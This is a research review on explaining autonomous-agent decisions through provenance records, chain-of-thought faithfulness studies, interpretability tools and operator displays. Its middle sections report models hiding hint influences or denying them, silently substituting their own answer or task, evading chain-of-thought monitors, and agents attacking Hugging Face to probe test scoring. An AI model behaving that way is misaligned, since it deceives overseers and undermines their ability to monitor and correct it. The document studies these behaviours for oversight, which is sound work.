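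With these answers in the record, an operator can find some bad decisions by applying the rule again. Brandes built a truthful record of one such decision. Under the rule, a change to a clinical trial was "material" only if it came after enrolment began, but the system had flagged an earlier change. All four checks accepted the record, but a reader could find the mistake by comparing the dates. For the relay, suppose the policy ruled out alerts based on position reports more than two minutes old, and the record showed that an alert was based on a ten-minute-old report. The operator could then show that the alert broke the policy, though it would still be up to the people who wrote the policy to judge whether two minutes was a sensible limit.

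## Recorded reasons and the agent's actual reasoning

Suppose the recorder has logged the candidate vehicles for the relay, and the component that chose among them has logged the reason "Vehicle 4 was the nearest." Even if that is true, the stated reason is faithful only if it produced the choice. How far a record can show this depends on the kind of program that chose.

### Three kinds of decision-maker

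A rule-based policy checker raises alerts only by applying its rule. If the graph contains the rule, the predicted distance and the limit, "The predicted distance was over the limit" fully explains why the checker raised the alert. Anyone can confirm this by repeating the comparison. When the logged values are correct, the explanation can be wrong only if the recorded rule differs from the one in the running software, for example after an update.

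A planner's record may leave out the options it discarded, as Shop3's does, but a replay can recover them. Given the same software, starting facts and way of breaking ties, a planner repeats the same search, and a developer can log every option it tries the second time. The developer may then find that a planner that stops at the first workable plan picked vehicle 4 because it came first in a list. An explanation that mentioned vehicle 4's short distance and full tank would be citing true facts that played no part in the choice.

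With a neural network, the recorder usually has only the input and the output. A developer who has the network can replay it and log every number it calculates, but those numbers don't come with labels such as "distance" or "fuel". These records can support the statement that the network received the positions of three vehicles and picked vehicle 4, but not an explanation of why it picked that one.

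### A chain of thought in the graph

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, but storing that chain of thought as an entity does not by itself solve this problem. The stored text proves only that a particular model call produced it before the action, not that it caused the action.

A language model writes one token at a time, and its input includes everything it has written so far, so the chain of thought was available to the model when it wrote the request to re-task vehicle 4. In PROV terms, that supports at most a "used" link. Treating the chain of thought as the reason would require a derivation link from the request to that text, which the recorder cannot observe. The text may have been available without contributing to the request, just as the painter in W3C's example had the mixed paint within reach but never put it on the canvas.

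An explanation generator should therefore write "Before choosing vehicle 4, the agent wrote that it was the nearest", not "The agent chose vehicle 4 because it was the nearest." The second version claims that the written reason led to the choice, which the record does not establish. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) lists this among the things a model's overseers would like to know, asking whether its chain of thought is "load-bearing" or a rationalisation of an answer it had already settled on.

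### Influences that models leave out

Researchers usually can't observe a model's reasoning directly, so they look for behaviour that doesn't fit what it wrote. One common method is to plant a hint favouring a particular answer in the prompt. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and compared the results with and without the hints. The hints reduced the models' accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks, but *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that the models' chains of thought did not mention this influence.

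Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer. When the models relied on the hint, they often acknowledged it less than 20% of the time, a figure Jia and Mu (2026) also cite in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* mentions reasoning models that denied seeing a hint they had demonstrably used.

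In the relay case, the hint might be a remark in an old message that vehicle 7 "usually does these jobs". The agent picks vehicle 7 and writes that the vehicle had the most fuel. If that is true, checking the text claim by claim against the log would find no error. To learn whether the remark influenced the choice, somebody would have to remove it and rerun the agent.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions, without artificial planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. For example, a model might agree that vehicle 4 is a better relay than vehicle 7, citing distance, and in a separate conversation agree that vehicle 7 is better, citing fuel. Either chain of thought would look sound on its own in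 a provenance graph.

Reasoning models did better in that study but were not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than their ordinary counterparts. That comparison used only one set of questions and one kind of hint, which tested whether the models deferred to the user.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can leave out a hint that influenced the answer and still be faithful. This seems right, because any short explanation is selective, and one that correctly gives two out of three influences isn't false. But the operator may care most about the missing influence, especially if it was an old remark that the agent should have ignored.

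The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. According to work cited in *Lie to Me*, a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors from its reasoning.

### Reasons that look responsible

A model can also state a reason openly and still mislead the reader. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed true to a source document on tasks that required it, and sorted the models' chains of thought by type. In this study, "faithful" means true to the document, a different sense from the one used so far.

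Claude Sonnet most often argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. It did this in 65.1% of its chains of thought for these documents, and in 96.7% of those on safety and social topics. When GPT-4o departed from a source, it mostly did so without saying so, in chains of thought that discussed the document's structure. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful of the three, with 81.3% of its chains of thought classed as faithful. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are now old models, so the patterns matter more than the rates.

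An operator who read only Claude's chain of thought would see what looked like a careful judgement about misinformation. They would need the original instruction to notice that the model had replaced its task with a different one. A recorder should therefore store the instruction and link it to the same model call as the chain of thought. Even then, the operator couldn't tell from the texts alone whether the concern about misinformation led the model to change its task or was a rationalisation.

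### When the agent needs its chain of thought

Jia and Mu tested whether written reasoning constrains the answer at all. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, and then did the following:

1. They altered one step, for example by changing a number or confidently asserting a wrong answer.
2. They deleted everything after that step.
3. They made the model continue from there, without a fresh start at the question.

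If the model followed the altered step to a wrong answer, the text had affected the result. Otherwise, it either corrected the mistake openly or carried on as though the mistake weren't there. The results below come from 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B, a small open model:

| Type of question | Correct answers before any alteration | Continuations that followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
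| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The text mattered more on questions that were harder for the model. But the changes were mostly to numbers for the mathematics questions and to wording for the others, so Jia and Mu also tested the missing combinations. Changes to wording misled the model in 6.5% of continuations on school mathematics, while changes to numbers misled it in 64.5% on hard multi-step arithmetic. Task difficulty therefore explains far more of the difference than the type of change does.

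The same pattern appeared in a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B. In a third, which had been trained for reasoning, errors spread much less and difficulty had a weaker effect.

The figures for following an error are fairly reliable. Two people independently labelled 500 continuations and agreed every time on whether the model had followed the error. The split between silent and open recovery is much less certain, because it changed greatly depending on the instructions Jia and Mu gave the language model that did most of the labelling.

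Jia and Mu's conclusion that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks is a little too strong. A model that continues past a planted mistake may have detected it without mentioning it, and might still have relied on the original, correct step. The test also does not show whether the text matches the model's internal computation, as Jia and Mu acknowledge.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. It also cites work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps producing reasoning long after its answer is fixed.

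Picking the nearest of three vehicles for the relay is so easy that the model may choose one before it writes anything. Its chain of thought would then be weak evidence of why it chose that vehicle. Scheduling relays for a dozen vehicles with different fuel limits is more likely to require the model to work through the problem in writing. If that schedule went wrong, an investigator could search the text for the step that introduced the mistake, and the later steps would be more likely to have depended on it.

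Which tasks need written reasoning also depends on the model, and the newest models can do more without it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in its chain of thought. OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability in GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier models, according to the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

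OpenAI reports that under adversarial conditions, such as an instruction to evade monitoring, Astra-class models could get past the monitors that read their chains of thought. The company found no sign that the model hid reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also found that Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

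The chain of thought is still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But a team that upgrades the model behind an agent can't assume the stored chains of thought will be as informative as before. The new model might get the same relay schedule right without writing out its working.

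### Testing a stated reason

An investigator can test an agent's stated reason by changing the factor it named. In a test described in *Position* (2026), the tester identifies the factors that the model presented as decisive in its chain of thought, writes a new prompt in which they differ, and checks whether the model behaves as its reasoning implied.

For the relay, the investigator would take the stored prompt, move vehicle 4 forty kilometres away and leave the rest unchanged. Since a model's answers can vary from run to run, each version needs many runs. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

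| Prompt | Runs that chose vehicle 4 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 20 | The choice is fairly stable. |
| Vehicle 4 is no longer the nearest | 17 of 20 | Distance made little difference. |
| Vehicle 4 is no longer first in the list | 5 of 20 | The order of the list mattered a great deal. |

The stated reason, distance, fails the test. The investigator had to think of list order as a possible reason, because nothing in the chain of thought pointed to it. Such a test can refute the reason an agent gave, but investigators have to come up with any reasons the agent left out. The test also measures how the agent tends to behave in nearly identical situations, which is strong but indirect evidence about the original run.

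The recorder could add the test result to the graph, attributed to the investigator, as DIVE evidence against the stated reason. The operator would then see the result alongside the agent's statement.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides existing tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness into contextual, parametric and mechanistic ones. Contextual tests change what the model reads, as in the relay example. One parametric test makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a single reasoning step, then checks whether the model's answer changes. Mechanistic tests examine the computation inside the model.

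The thesis found that contextual and parametric faithfulness are related but asymmetric, and warns that training a model to improve on one measure may not improve it on another. Developers who advertise a "faithful" model should specify which test it passed.

### Looking inside the model

Existing faithfulness tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) attributes this objection to Parcalabescu and Frank. Interpretability research offers a more direct check because it studies the model's internal computation.

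In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team traced how one of its models added two numbers. One pathway approximated the sum, while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's explanations of addition, but had learned to add in a different way.

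The model gave this description after the fact, so it isn't direct evidence about chains of thought written before an answer. But it does suggest that asking an agent to explain an action later can be misleading, because the answer may be a good description of how people do the task rather than how the agent did it.

A newer tool translates internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. An activation is the long list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one point in a text. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for a close match, which the team measures as follows:

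FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

FVE stands for "fraction of variance explained". A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The versions the team evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the team had to check separately whether the descriptions were informative.

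One of their cases shows what such a tool could add to a provenance record. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict.

A log of that run would contain a tool request, a result of 492 and an answer of 491. A program could detect that the numbers differ, but not where 491 came from. A template that assumed the usual sequence would produce the false sentence "The agent calculated the answer with the code tool". The descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then returned to that value. The team confirmed this with a different technique, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, and found that the model had drawn on both numbers but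 more strongly on its own.

The tool can also reveal influences that a model never mentions in its output. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while a separate instruction indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the descriptions of its activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether this mattered by changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converting the edited text back into numbers, and using the difference to adjust the model's internal state. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This test is considerably better evidence than a plausible description alone because it combines a reading of the internal state with an intervention.

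However, the descriptions often contain invented details. They can include quotations that appear nowhere in the prompt, or name a specific king when the text only concerned his dynasty. Claims are more reliable when they concern broad themes or recur at several points in the text. If the graph contains the full prompt, a program can check claims about the prompt against it, but it can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way.

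The tool also misses things. In one safety test, some of the model's responses showed that it suspected it was being tested, but the tool detected this suspicion less often than a reader of the text did. The team sampled only fifty points in each long response, but even the descriptions from right next to the words that expressed the suspicion did not show it.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe another kind of tool, an improved "lens" that lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In their evaluations, it found the intermediate values used in the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. All such tools need access to the model's internal activity, which a team has if it runs an open model but depends on the developer for if it uses a closed model over the internet.

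Lindsey writes that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR had about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought from OpenAI agents involved in an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Even so, METR could conclude only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how a program scored the agents' tests.

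Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect activations directly as models put less of their reasoning into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using the tool that translates activations into text to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods. A recorder could store the tool's text as an entity attributed to the tool, separate from the agent's own statement. If the text suggested that the agent had favoured vehicle 4 because of its place in the list, an investigator would have a specific reason to reorder the list and run the agent again.

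## Speech, maps, timelines and virtual narrators

An operator supervising a dozen vehicles has to take in each explanation while the mission continues, so Allied IMPACT's developers spread explanations over several channels, including speech, text and a map.

### The explanation display in Allied IMPACT

The operator first received a notification. Wark and colleagues expected operators to have several events on their hands at once, so the system announced that the recorder had detected a change and that an explanation was ready. The explanation itself ran on a separate display at the operator's workstation. Cunningham and colleagues show it with three parts:

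- A virtual human, an animated figure, told the story aloud, with captions and pictures.
- A map kept pace with the narration and highlighted the vehicles and places involved.
- A web page held the content of the story, so the operator could look things up.

In the intelligence-report case, the narrator described the steps that led from the updated report to the suggestion about the aircraft, while a table listed the same steps in order. According to *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019), the narrator also gave mission briefings, answered questions, reported the status of vehicles and explained recommended plans.

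The developers thought a narrator's story helps an operator who arrives without the context, but that it should be reduced to an ordinary display as the operator becomes familiar with the situation. An operator who had watched the drone all morning might need only a changed symbol on the map.

Allied IMPACT's developers never published a comparison of speech with other ways of announcing a decision, but some of their reasons are clear from related work. In *Evaluating a virtual human storyteller for improved decision support*, Blackmore, Smith and colleagues, two of whom helped develop Allied IMPACT, cite a principle from research on multimedia learning that people learn more deeply from spoken narration than from printed words. Speech also leaves the operator's eyes free for the map and reaches someone who is looking at another screen.

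These advantages are greatest when the message is short. At 150 words a minute, the sentence "Another vehicle is now relaying communications because the surveillance drone was about to go out of range" takes about seven seconds to speak, and the full text from the four-level relay tree takes about 24 seconds. Most people could read the full text faster and skip the parts they already knew.

### One tree for several channels

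Rhetorical Structure Theory can describe more than sentences. *The application of rhetorical structure theory to interactive news program generation* (2001) applied it to video, with rules that select clips by their rhetorical function. In Allied IMPACT, every element of the presentation had a rhetorical relation to another element, so a highlight on the map could be a satellite of a spoken sentence, just as another sentence could.

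The developers did not publish a full layout for the relay case. One possible layout, using the tree for the new tasking, would be:

| Part of the tree | Role | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle has changed jobs. | Preparation | Notification |
| The task manager re-tasked a second vehicle. | Nucleus | Speech and caption, with the vehicle highlighted |
| The drone was about to go out of range. | Elaboration | Speech, with the drone highlighted |
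| A policy limits how far the drone may go. | Background | A circle on the map |
| A track report gave the drone's position and heading. | Elaboration | An arrow on the map, with the report on the reference page |

The circle and the arrow don't lengthen the narration, so this version can include the range policy and the track report. When the program prunes a branch, it can remove the sentence and its drawing together.

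The program has to determine what each channel will contain before it writes the narration, because the narration may refer to the other channels. If the narrator mentions "the limit shown on the map" but the program has pruned the circle that marks it, the operator will look for something that isn't there.

The map also has to match the moment the narrator describes. The drone may have turned back by the time the operator plays the explanation, so a live map could show it well inside the limit while the narrator describes it as about to leave. A map of the positions at the time of the alert would match the narration, but the operator might mistake them for current positions. A separate explanation display reduces that risk, and showing the time on the map would reduce it further.

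### The interactive timeline

A narrator can cover only part of a large graph. Cunningham and colleagues built their timeline as an alternative for an analyst or commander who wants to explore the record. Time runs from left to right, and each PROV agent or object has its own row. An icon marks when it first takes part, and boxes along the row describe what happened.

To fill the boxes, a program turns the PROV record into subject-verb-object entries, which state who acted, what they did, and whom or what they acted on. One box can hold several entries. The relay case could look like this, provided the recorder had logged the operator's working agreement:

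| When it appears | Subject | Verb | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Operator | allowed | automatic relays |
| After one click | Policy checker | raised | alert |
| After one click | Plan monitor | requested | relay |
| After one click | Task manager | re-tasked | second vehicle |
| After two clicks | Policy checker | used | track report |

In this example, the user first sees a row for each person. Clicking an activity in a row opens the rows of the systems involved, and clicking the same activity again opens the messages. Hovering over an item shows a card with its recorded properties, such as the time of the track report.

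A designer can instead filter the timeline by each item's depth score from the rhetorical tree, but this would leave out the operator's permission, because it isn't in the relay tree. Filtering by score suits a question about one result, while ordering by kind suits someone who wants to know which people were involved.

The subject-verb-object form fits actions better than derivations. "The alert came from the track report" links two entities, neither of which did anything. A designer can write "policy checker used track report" instead, but that leaves out the derivation unless the timeline also has a line between the alert and its source.

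### Listening and searching

A narration fixes the order and the pace. This helps someone who doesn't yet know what to look for, because the designer can describe the drone's situation before the re-tasking and point to each vehicle in turn. But a listener who misses a word has to replay it or find it on the reference page, and someone who only wants to know how old the track report was must listen to everything before it.

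With the timeline, the operator can go straight to the track report, but they have to know that it's worth opening, and searching takes their eyes off the mission. Because the events are in chronological order, the operator also has to work out which earlier ones mattered. Vered and colleagues found that people who chose which parts of an agent's reasoning to see had a lower workload than people who had to review everything in a set order, with no loss of performance, though neither group heard a narrator.

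In *Graphical Narrative Interfaces*, Nakano and Goodrich observe that most displays for human-robot teams show data in real time and take much longer to use as the information becomes more complex. They propose graphical summaries in story form, built from accumulated data. As in a narration, an author selects and arranges the events, but the reader controls the pace.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest combining the narrator with the timeline, which seems right for the relay. The narrator could give the seven-second version, and the timeline could open at the re-tasking in case the operator had doubts. They expected the timeline to handle much larger graphs than the narrator could, but had not yet tested this.

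### Autonomous Warrior 2018

In November 2018, the team took Allied IMPACT to Autonomous Warrior, a military trial at Jervis Bay, Australia, where the system generated provenance explanations and presented them through the narrator. The timeline came later, in response to the limits of presenting them this way.

In the evaluation's six live trials, an experienced operator ran the system while seven experts from Australia, Britain, the United States and Canada watched and rated it. The scenarios were counter-smuggling, protecting a unit and an attack on a base. In seven hour-long simulated trials, the experts ran the system themselves and dealt with 35 tasks. Pongracic and colleagues report that one operator managed 17 unmanned vehicles, six of them real.

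| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mission completed | More than 92% on average |
| Response to an intruder | About 100 seconds on average |
| Answer to a commander's question | 69 seconds on average, with over 95% accuracy |
| Situation awareness | Rated "high" overall |
| Workload | Acceptable, though operators dropped some less valuable tasks |
| Trust | Varied between experts |

Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. The results are encouraging for the system as a whole, but every trial included the narrator, so its contribution can't be isolated. The closest measure of understanding is how accurately operators answered commanders, but they could have found the answers on any of their displays.

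The slides also don't report any test of whether an expert who had heard an explanation could say why a vehicle had changed jobs. No controlled test of Allied IMPACT's provenance explanations appears to exist. The closest evidence comes from experiments with the same laboratory's narrator and from studies of other systems.

### Text, voice and virtual human compared

Blackmore and colleagues tested the narrator on 87 students in 2019. Each student watched a video of just under three minutes that described who was involved in a fictional conflict, what they did and where. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three versions. One group read the story as text over pictures. Another heard a synthetic voice with the pictures, and the third heard the same voice from a virtual human who appeared on screen like a newsreader. The students then answered questions worth 25 marks.

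The three groups' average scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.87), nor did their workload ratings (p = 0.71). Blackmore and colleagues call it promising that the highest scores came from the virtual-human group. That group's scores were also the most spread out, so a few high scores are weak evidence of how the narrator affected most people.

The test was too hard to be very informative. Students averaged about 5 marks out of 25, and the highest score was 14. With scores this low, a useful difference between the versions could easily go undetected. The students also had nothing else to do while they watched, whereas the main argument for speech is that an operator's eyes are busy.

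Smith (2021) describes a follow-up with more practical tasks in *Evaluating instruction quality across narrative modality*. People who received instructions from the virtual human tended to do better at navigation, marking up maps and allocating resources than people who received them as text or audio, and their cognitive load also seemed lower. This is the best result so far for the narrator, but the instructions were for tasks people were about to do, whereas an operator who asks about the relay needs to judge something the system has already done.

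### Typed conversation beside a map

A commercial display for underwater vehicles had a map and a status table. Researchers added a text-based assistant called MIRIAM, which answered questions such as how far a survey had got and warned about faults and low batteries. In *Keep Me in the Loop*, Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018) tested the combination on 16 engineers who had worked on the original display.

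The engineers watched a recorded simulation of one vehicle's mission at eight times normal speed. The experimenter paused it at set points and asked eight questions in all, such as whether the battery would last until recovery. After each answer, the engineers named their source. On average, they used the chat for 6.3 answers and the original display for 3.9, sometimes using both for the same answer.

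People who used the chat more tended to answer more questions correctly (a correlation of 0.72, after allowing for how much each person liked to think in diagrams). Those who relied more on the original display tended to answer fewer correctly (−0.58). These are largely the same result, because people who relied more on one source usually relied less on the other.

Robb and colleagues conclude that adding conversation supports situation awareness. But every participant had both the chat and the map, so the study didn't test how well they would have done with the map alone. The best-informed engineers may simply have been quicker to see what the chat was good for. The scores also varied little, with everyone getting between five and eight answers right.

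The engineers seem to have looked up their answers while the simulation was paused, and a chat that replies "The vehicle has completed 20% of Survey0" is well suited to that. Letting them look up answers is a weaker test of what they already had in mind. An operator needs that knowledge to notice a mistaken relay without a prompt. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) used a stricter design to compare augmented reality with a mobile display of a robot's state. The researchers randomly assigned 15 people to each display, and a headset blocked the participants' view while they answered.

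One engineer wanted locations in the chat to link to the map, and another wanted sound for critical alarms. Two said there was sometimes too much information. The developers later added speech to MIRIAM, and *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020) describes a version with a robot head as its face. It also recounts that MIRIAM's explanations had "marginally improved" operators' understanding of what the vehicles were doing and how they worked.

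Conversational interfaces can also misinterpret what users say. In *Automation Bias with a Conversational Interface*, people reported information in ordinary language, then accepted or rejected the interpretation a program displayed. The program was right 92% of the time, but some users accepted wrong interpretations. For the relay, a program might mistake a question about vehicle 4 for one about vehicle 14 and give an accurate account of vehicle 14. Highlighting the vehicle on the map would make that mistake easier to catch than speech alone.

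### When a second channel helps

Psychologists explain the benefit of two channels with multiple resources theory, which holds that two streams of information compete more when both are visual than when one is visual and the other is heard. On this theory, a spoken description of the relay should interfere less with watching a map than a written one would.

Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar (2026), in *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR*, tested something similar in a simulated command centre with three wall screens and a tabletop display. Thirty-five military cadets and student veterans each used nine simulated drones to protect a convoy, while an eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map. When a participant missed an important event, such as the loss of a drone, the system drew their attention to it. In one trial it used only visual cues, such as a message or a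 flashing box, and in the other it added a beep and a short spoken message.

Adding sound raised the performance score by an estimated 8.8 points out of 100 (p = 0.049). The score combined the convoy's condition, the time taken and the participant's reports of late air strikes. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 18 points, and it comes from a regression with automatically selected predictors, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

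That regression also held several measures of eye movement constant. The sounds were meant to change where people looked, so the 8.8 points may not match the total effect of adding them. There is still good reason to expect a benefit, because someone looking at a different screen won't see a flashing box.

Jei and colleagues gave the cues only when a participant was looking in the wrong place, to avoid overloading people who had already noticed the event. Allied IMPACT's narrator could likewise use speech to direct the operator's attention to the second vehicle only when they weren't already watching it. Otherwise, a caption might be enough.

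These alerts only had to tell people where to look, though, and explanations are harder for the listener to follow. In *Can we talk?*, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues noted how little research existed on spoken communication from automation and proposed that conversation by voice would work best. They gave people a talking software teammate in an experiment and concluded that such an agent can improve a team's performance.

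If a commander speaks over the radio during the narration, the operator has to follow two voices. Two channels can also compete when one is seen and the other is heard. If captions repeat the narration word for word, a fast reader finishes each line early and then waits for the voice. Captions are still useful in a noisy room, so it would be sensible to let the operator switch off either the voice or the captions.

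An experiment's design determines which of these effects it can detect. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) randomly assigned 340 drivers to text explanations, text explanations with simultaneous voice, or no explanation. It had no voice-only group, so it can test whether adding voice to text helps, but not whether voice could replace text. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared a visual display, a vibrating vest and both together, for a ground vehicle and a drone, and every participant tried all the combinations.

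The vest study also analyses the parts of situation awareness separately, because a modality might help with one part but not another. In the relay case, a vibration could tell the operator that a vehicle had changed jobs, but the operator would still need words or a map to learn about the range limit.

### What a human-like narrator adds

A face attracts attention, which helps only if people need to look at the face. *Advantages of Multimodal versus Verbal-Only Robot-to-Human Communication* (2023) tracked where people looked while a small human-like robot gave them instructions. When the robot only spoke, their gaze spread over the robot and the equipment around it. When it also communicated in other ways, their gaze settled on its face. Blackmore and colleagues describe similar research on teaching videos, in which viewers looked less at the task area because they were looking at the instructor's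 face, but learned just as much.

In the relay case, the map is the equivalent of the task area. A virtual human beside it gives the operator a second thing to look at, and the voice would work without one. A designer who wants the face could show it during the announcement and remove it once the map begins to highlight vehicles.

Animation doesn't reliably make a speaker more convincing either. Parmar, Ólafsson and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Combinatorics of Virtual Agent Design Space to Maximize Persuasion*, found that a virtual health counsellor was most persuasive with the least animation. They suggest animation distracted people from the message. Persuasion is the wrong goal for Allied IMPACT, because a more persuasive narrator would also make operators more likely to accept a mistaken relay.

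Wark and colleagues had the better goal of creating virtual humans that would manage trust and convey uncertainty, risk, importance and urgency through their behaviour. A worried tone could warn the operator about a doubtful track report more quickly than an extra sentence. But that tone would be a claim about the report, just as "because" is a claim about cause, and the relay graph contains nothing to support it. Without a confidence rating or at least the report's age, the narrator would describe a ten-minute-old position as calmly as a fresh one, and a text checker that compares sentences with the graph wouldn't detect the problem.

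If the recorder stored DIVE's confidence ratings, a designer could tie the narrator's voice to them. Any warning the narrator gives by voice or expression should also appear in the caption, because people may interpret the same expression differently and an operator watching the map won't see it.

A human presence may make people feel better informed than they are. Blackmore and colleagues cite a study in which seeing the instructor on screen made viewers feel they had learned more but did not improve how well they could apply it. An operator who is overconfident in this way might accept the relay without checking the track report.

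An experiment could test this by giving some operators an accurate explanation and others one based on an outdated report, each with and without the virtual human. Asking operators how much they trust the narrator would not be enough, since trust is useful only when the explanation is accurate. The simulation could also pause for questions about what operators perceive, what it means and what will happen next. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) did this five times with 66 people. If the narrator made operators more willing to accept both the accurate and the outdated explanations, it would have raised their trust without improving their judgement.

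## How content and timing affect operators' understanding and trust

Designers have to decide what to tell operators, how much and when, whether the explanation is spoken or written. Researchers who study the control of unmanned vehicles often use the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014, to choose what an explanation includes.

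### What the transparency model asks for

The model has three levels, each of which adds to the one before. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, summarise them as the agent's goals and intentions, the reasons behind its advice, and the outcomes it projects. Designers often show the agent's current state at level 1 and the uncertainty of its projections at level 3. A provenance graph records the past, so it covers the levels unevenly:

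| Level | What the operator should learn about the relay | What the graph contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State and plans | A second vehicle is relaying and will do so until the drone turns back. | The new tasking, as issued | The vehicle's present position, and the end of the relay unless a recorded plan gives it |
| 2. Reasons | The drone was about to go out of range. | The alert, the request, the policy and the track report | The options that the task manager rejected |
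| 3. Projected outcomes | Contact should hold for twenty minutes, but the abandoned job will finish late. | The forecast in the alert | Any forecast that no component wrote down, and usually the uncertainty |

A provenance explanation is therefore mostly a level 2 explanation. The live map has to supply the current state, and a planner has to supply the forecasts.

The graph can still help with level 3 by showing how accurate earlier forecasts were. If the recorder logs the policy checker's predicted positions, a program could compare them with later track reports and, after a few weeks, show the operator how far off the predictions usually are. This would help the operator decide how much to trust the next alert.

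A 2018 revision of the model, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, adds transparency from the person to the agent. Allied IMPACT's model of what the operator already knows is a modest example.

### Four outcomes that researchers need to keep apart

An explanation can improve one outcome and leave another unchanged or make it worse. Four matter most here:

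| Outcome | A good measure for the relay | A weaker substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the mental model | Can the operator predict what the system would do if the drone turned back? | Whether operators feel they understand |
| Detection of the agent's errors | Does the operator cancel a relay that rests on an outdated report? | The share of all decisions that were right |
| Workload | Does the operator miss events involving other vehicles, or report more effort? | Time spent on the relay alone |
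| Trust | Does the operator rely on the system more when it is right than when it is wrong? | An average trust rating |

A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system does and how it works.

Higher trust helps only when it matches the agent's reliability. Suppose nine out of ten relays are sound and an operator cancels half of them. More trust would help this operator. But if a software fault made half of the relays mistaken, the same increase in trust would lead the operator to let many more mistaken relays through.

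### Several brief reasons or one detailed reason

Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, who developed MIRIAM, the chat assistant for underwater vehicles, tested how much an explanation should contain (*Explainable Autonomy*, 2018). They varied the number of reasons, which they called completeness, and the amount of detail in each, or soundness. Their 21 participants all worked with software for underwater vehicles. Each watched three recorded missions in which an operator typed a question such as "Why is the vehicle spiralling up?" Seven people saw each version of the answers and rated, from 1 to 7, how much the explanations increased their understanding.

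| Version | Example answer | How the vehicles work | What they were doing | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several detailed reasons | It may be taking a GPS fix before the survey to improve the data, or moving to its safe depth of five metres. | 5.05 | 5.57 | 77% |
| One detailed reason | It is taking a GPS fix before the survey to improve the data. | 4.81 | 5.19 | 68% |
| Several brief reasons | It may be taking a GPS fix, or moving to its safe depth. | 5.57 | 6.14 | 72% |

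Several brief reasons scored significantly higher than either alternative on both ratings of understanding. The differences in trust were not significant.

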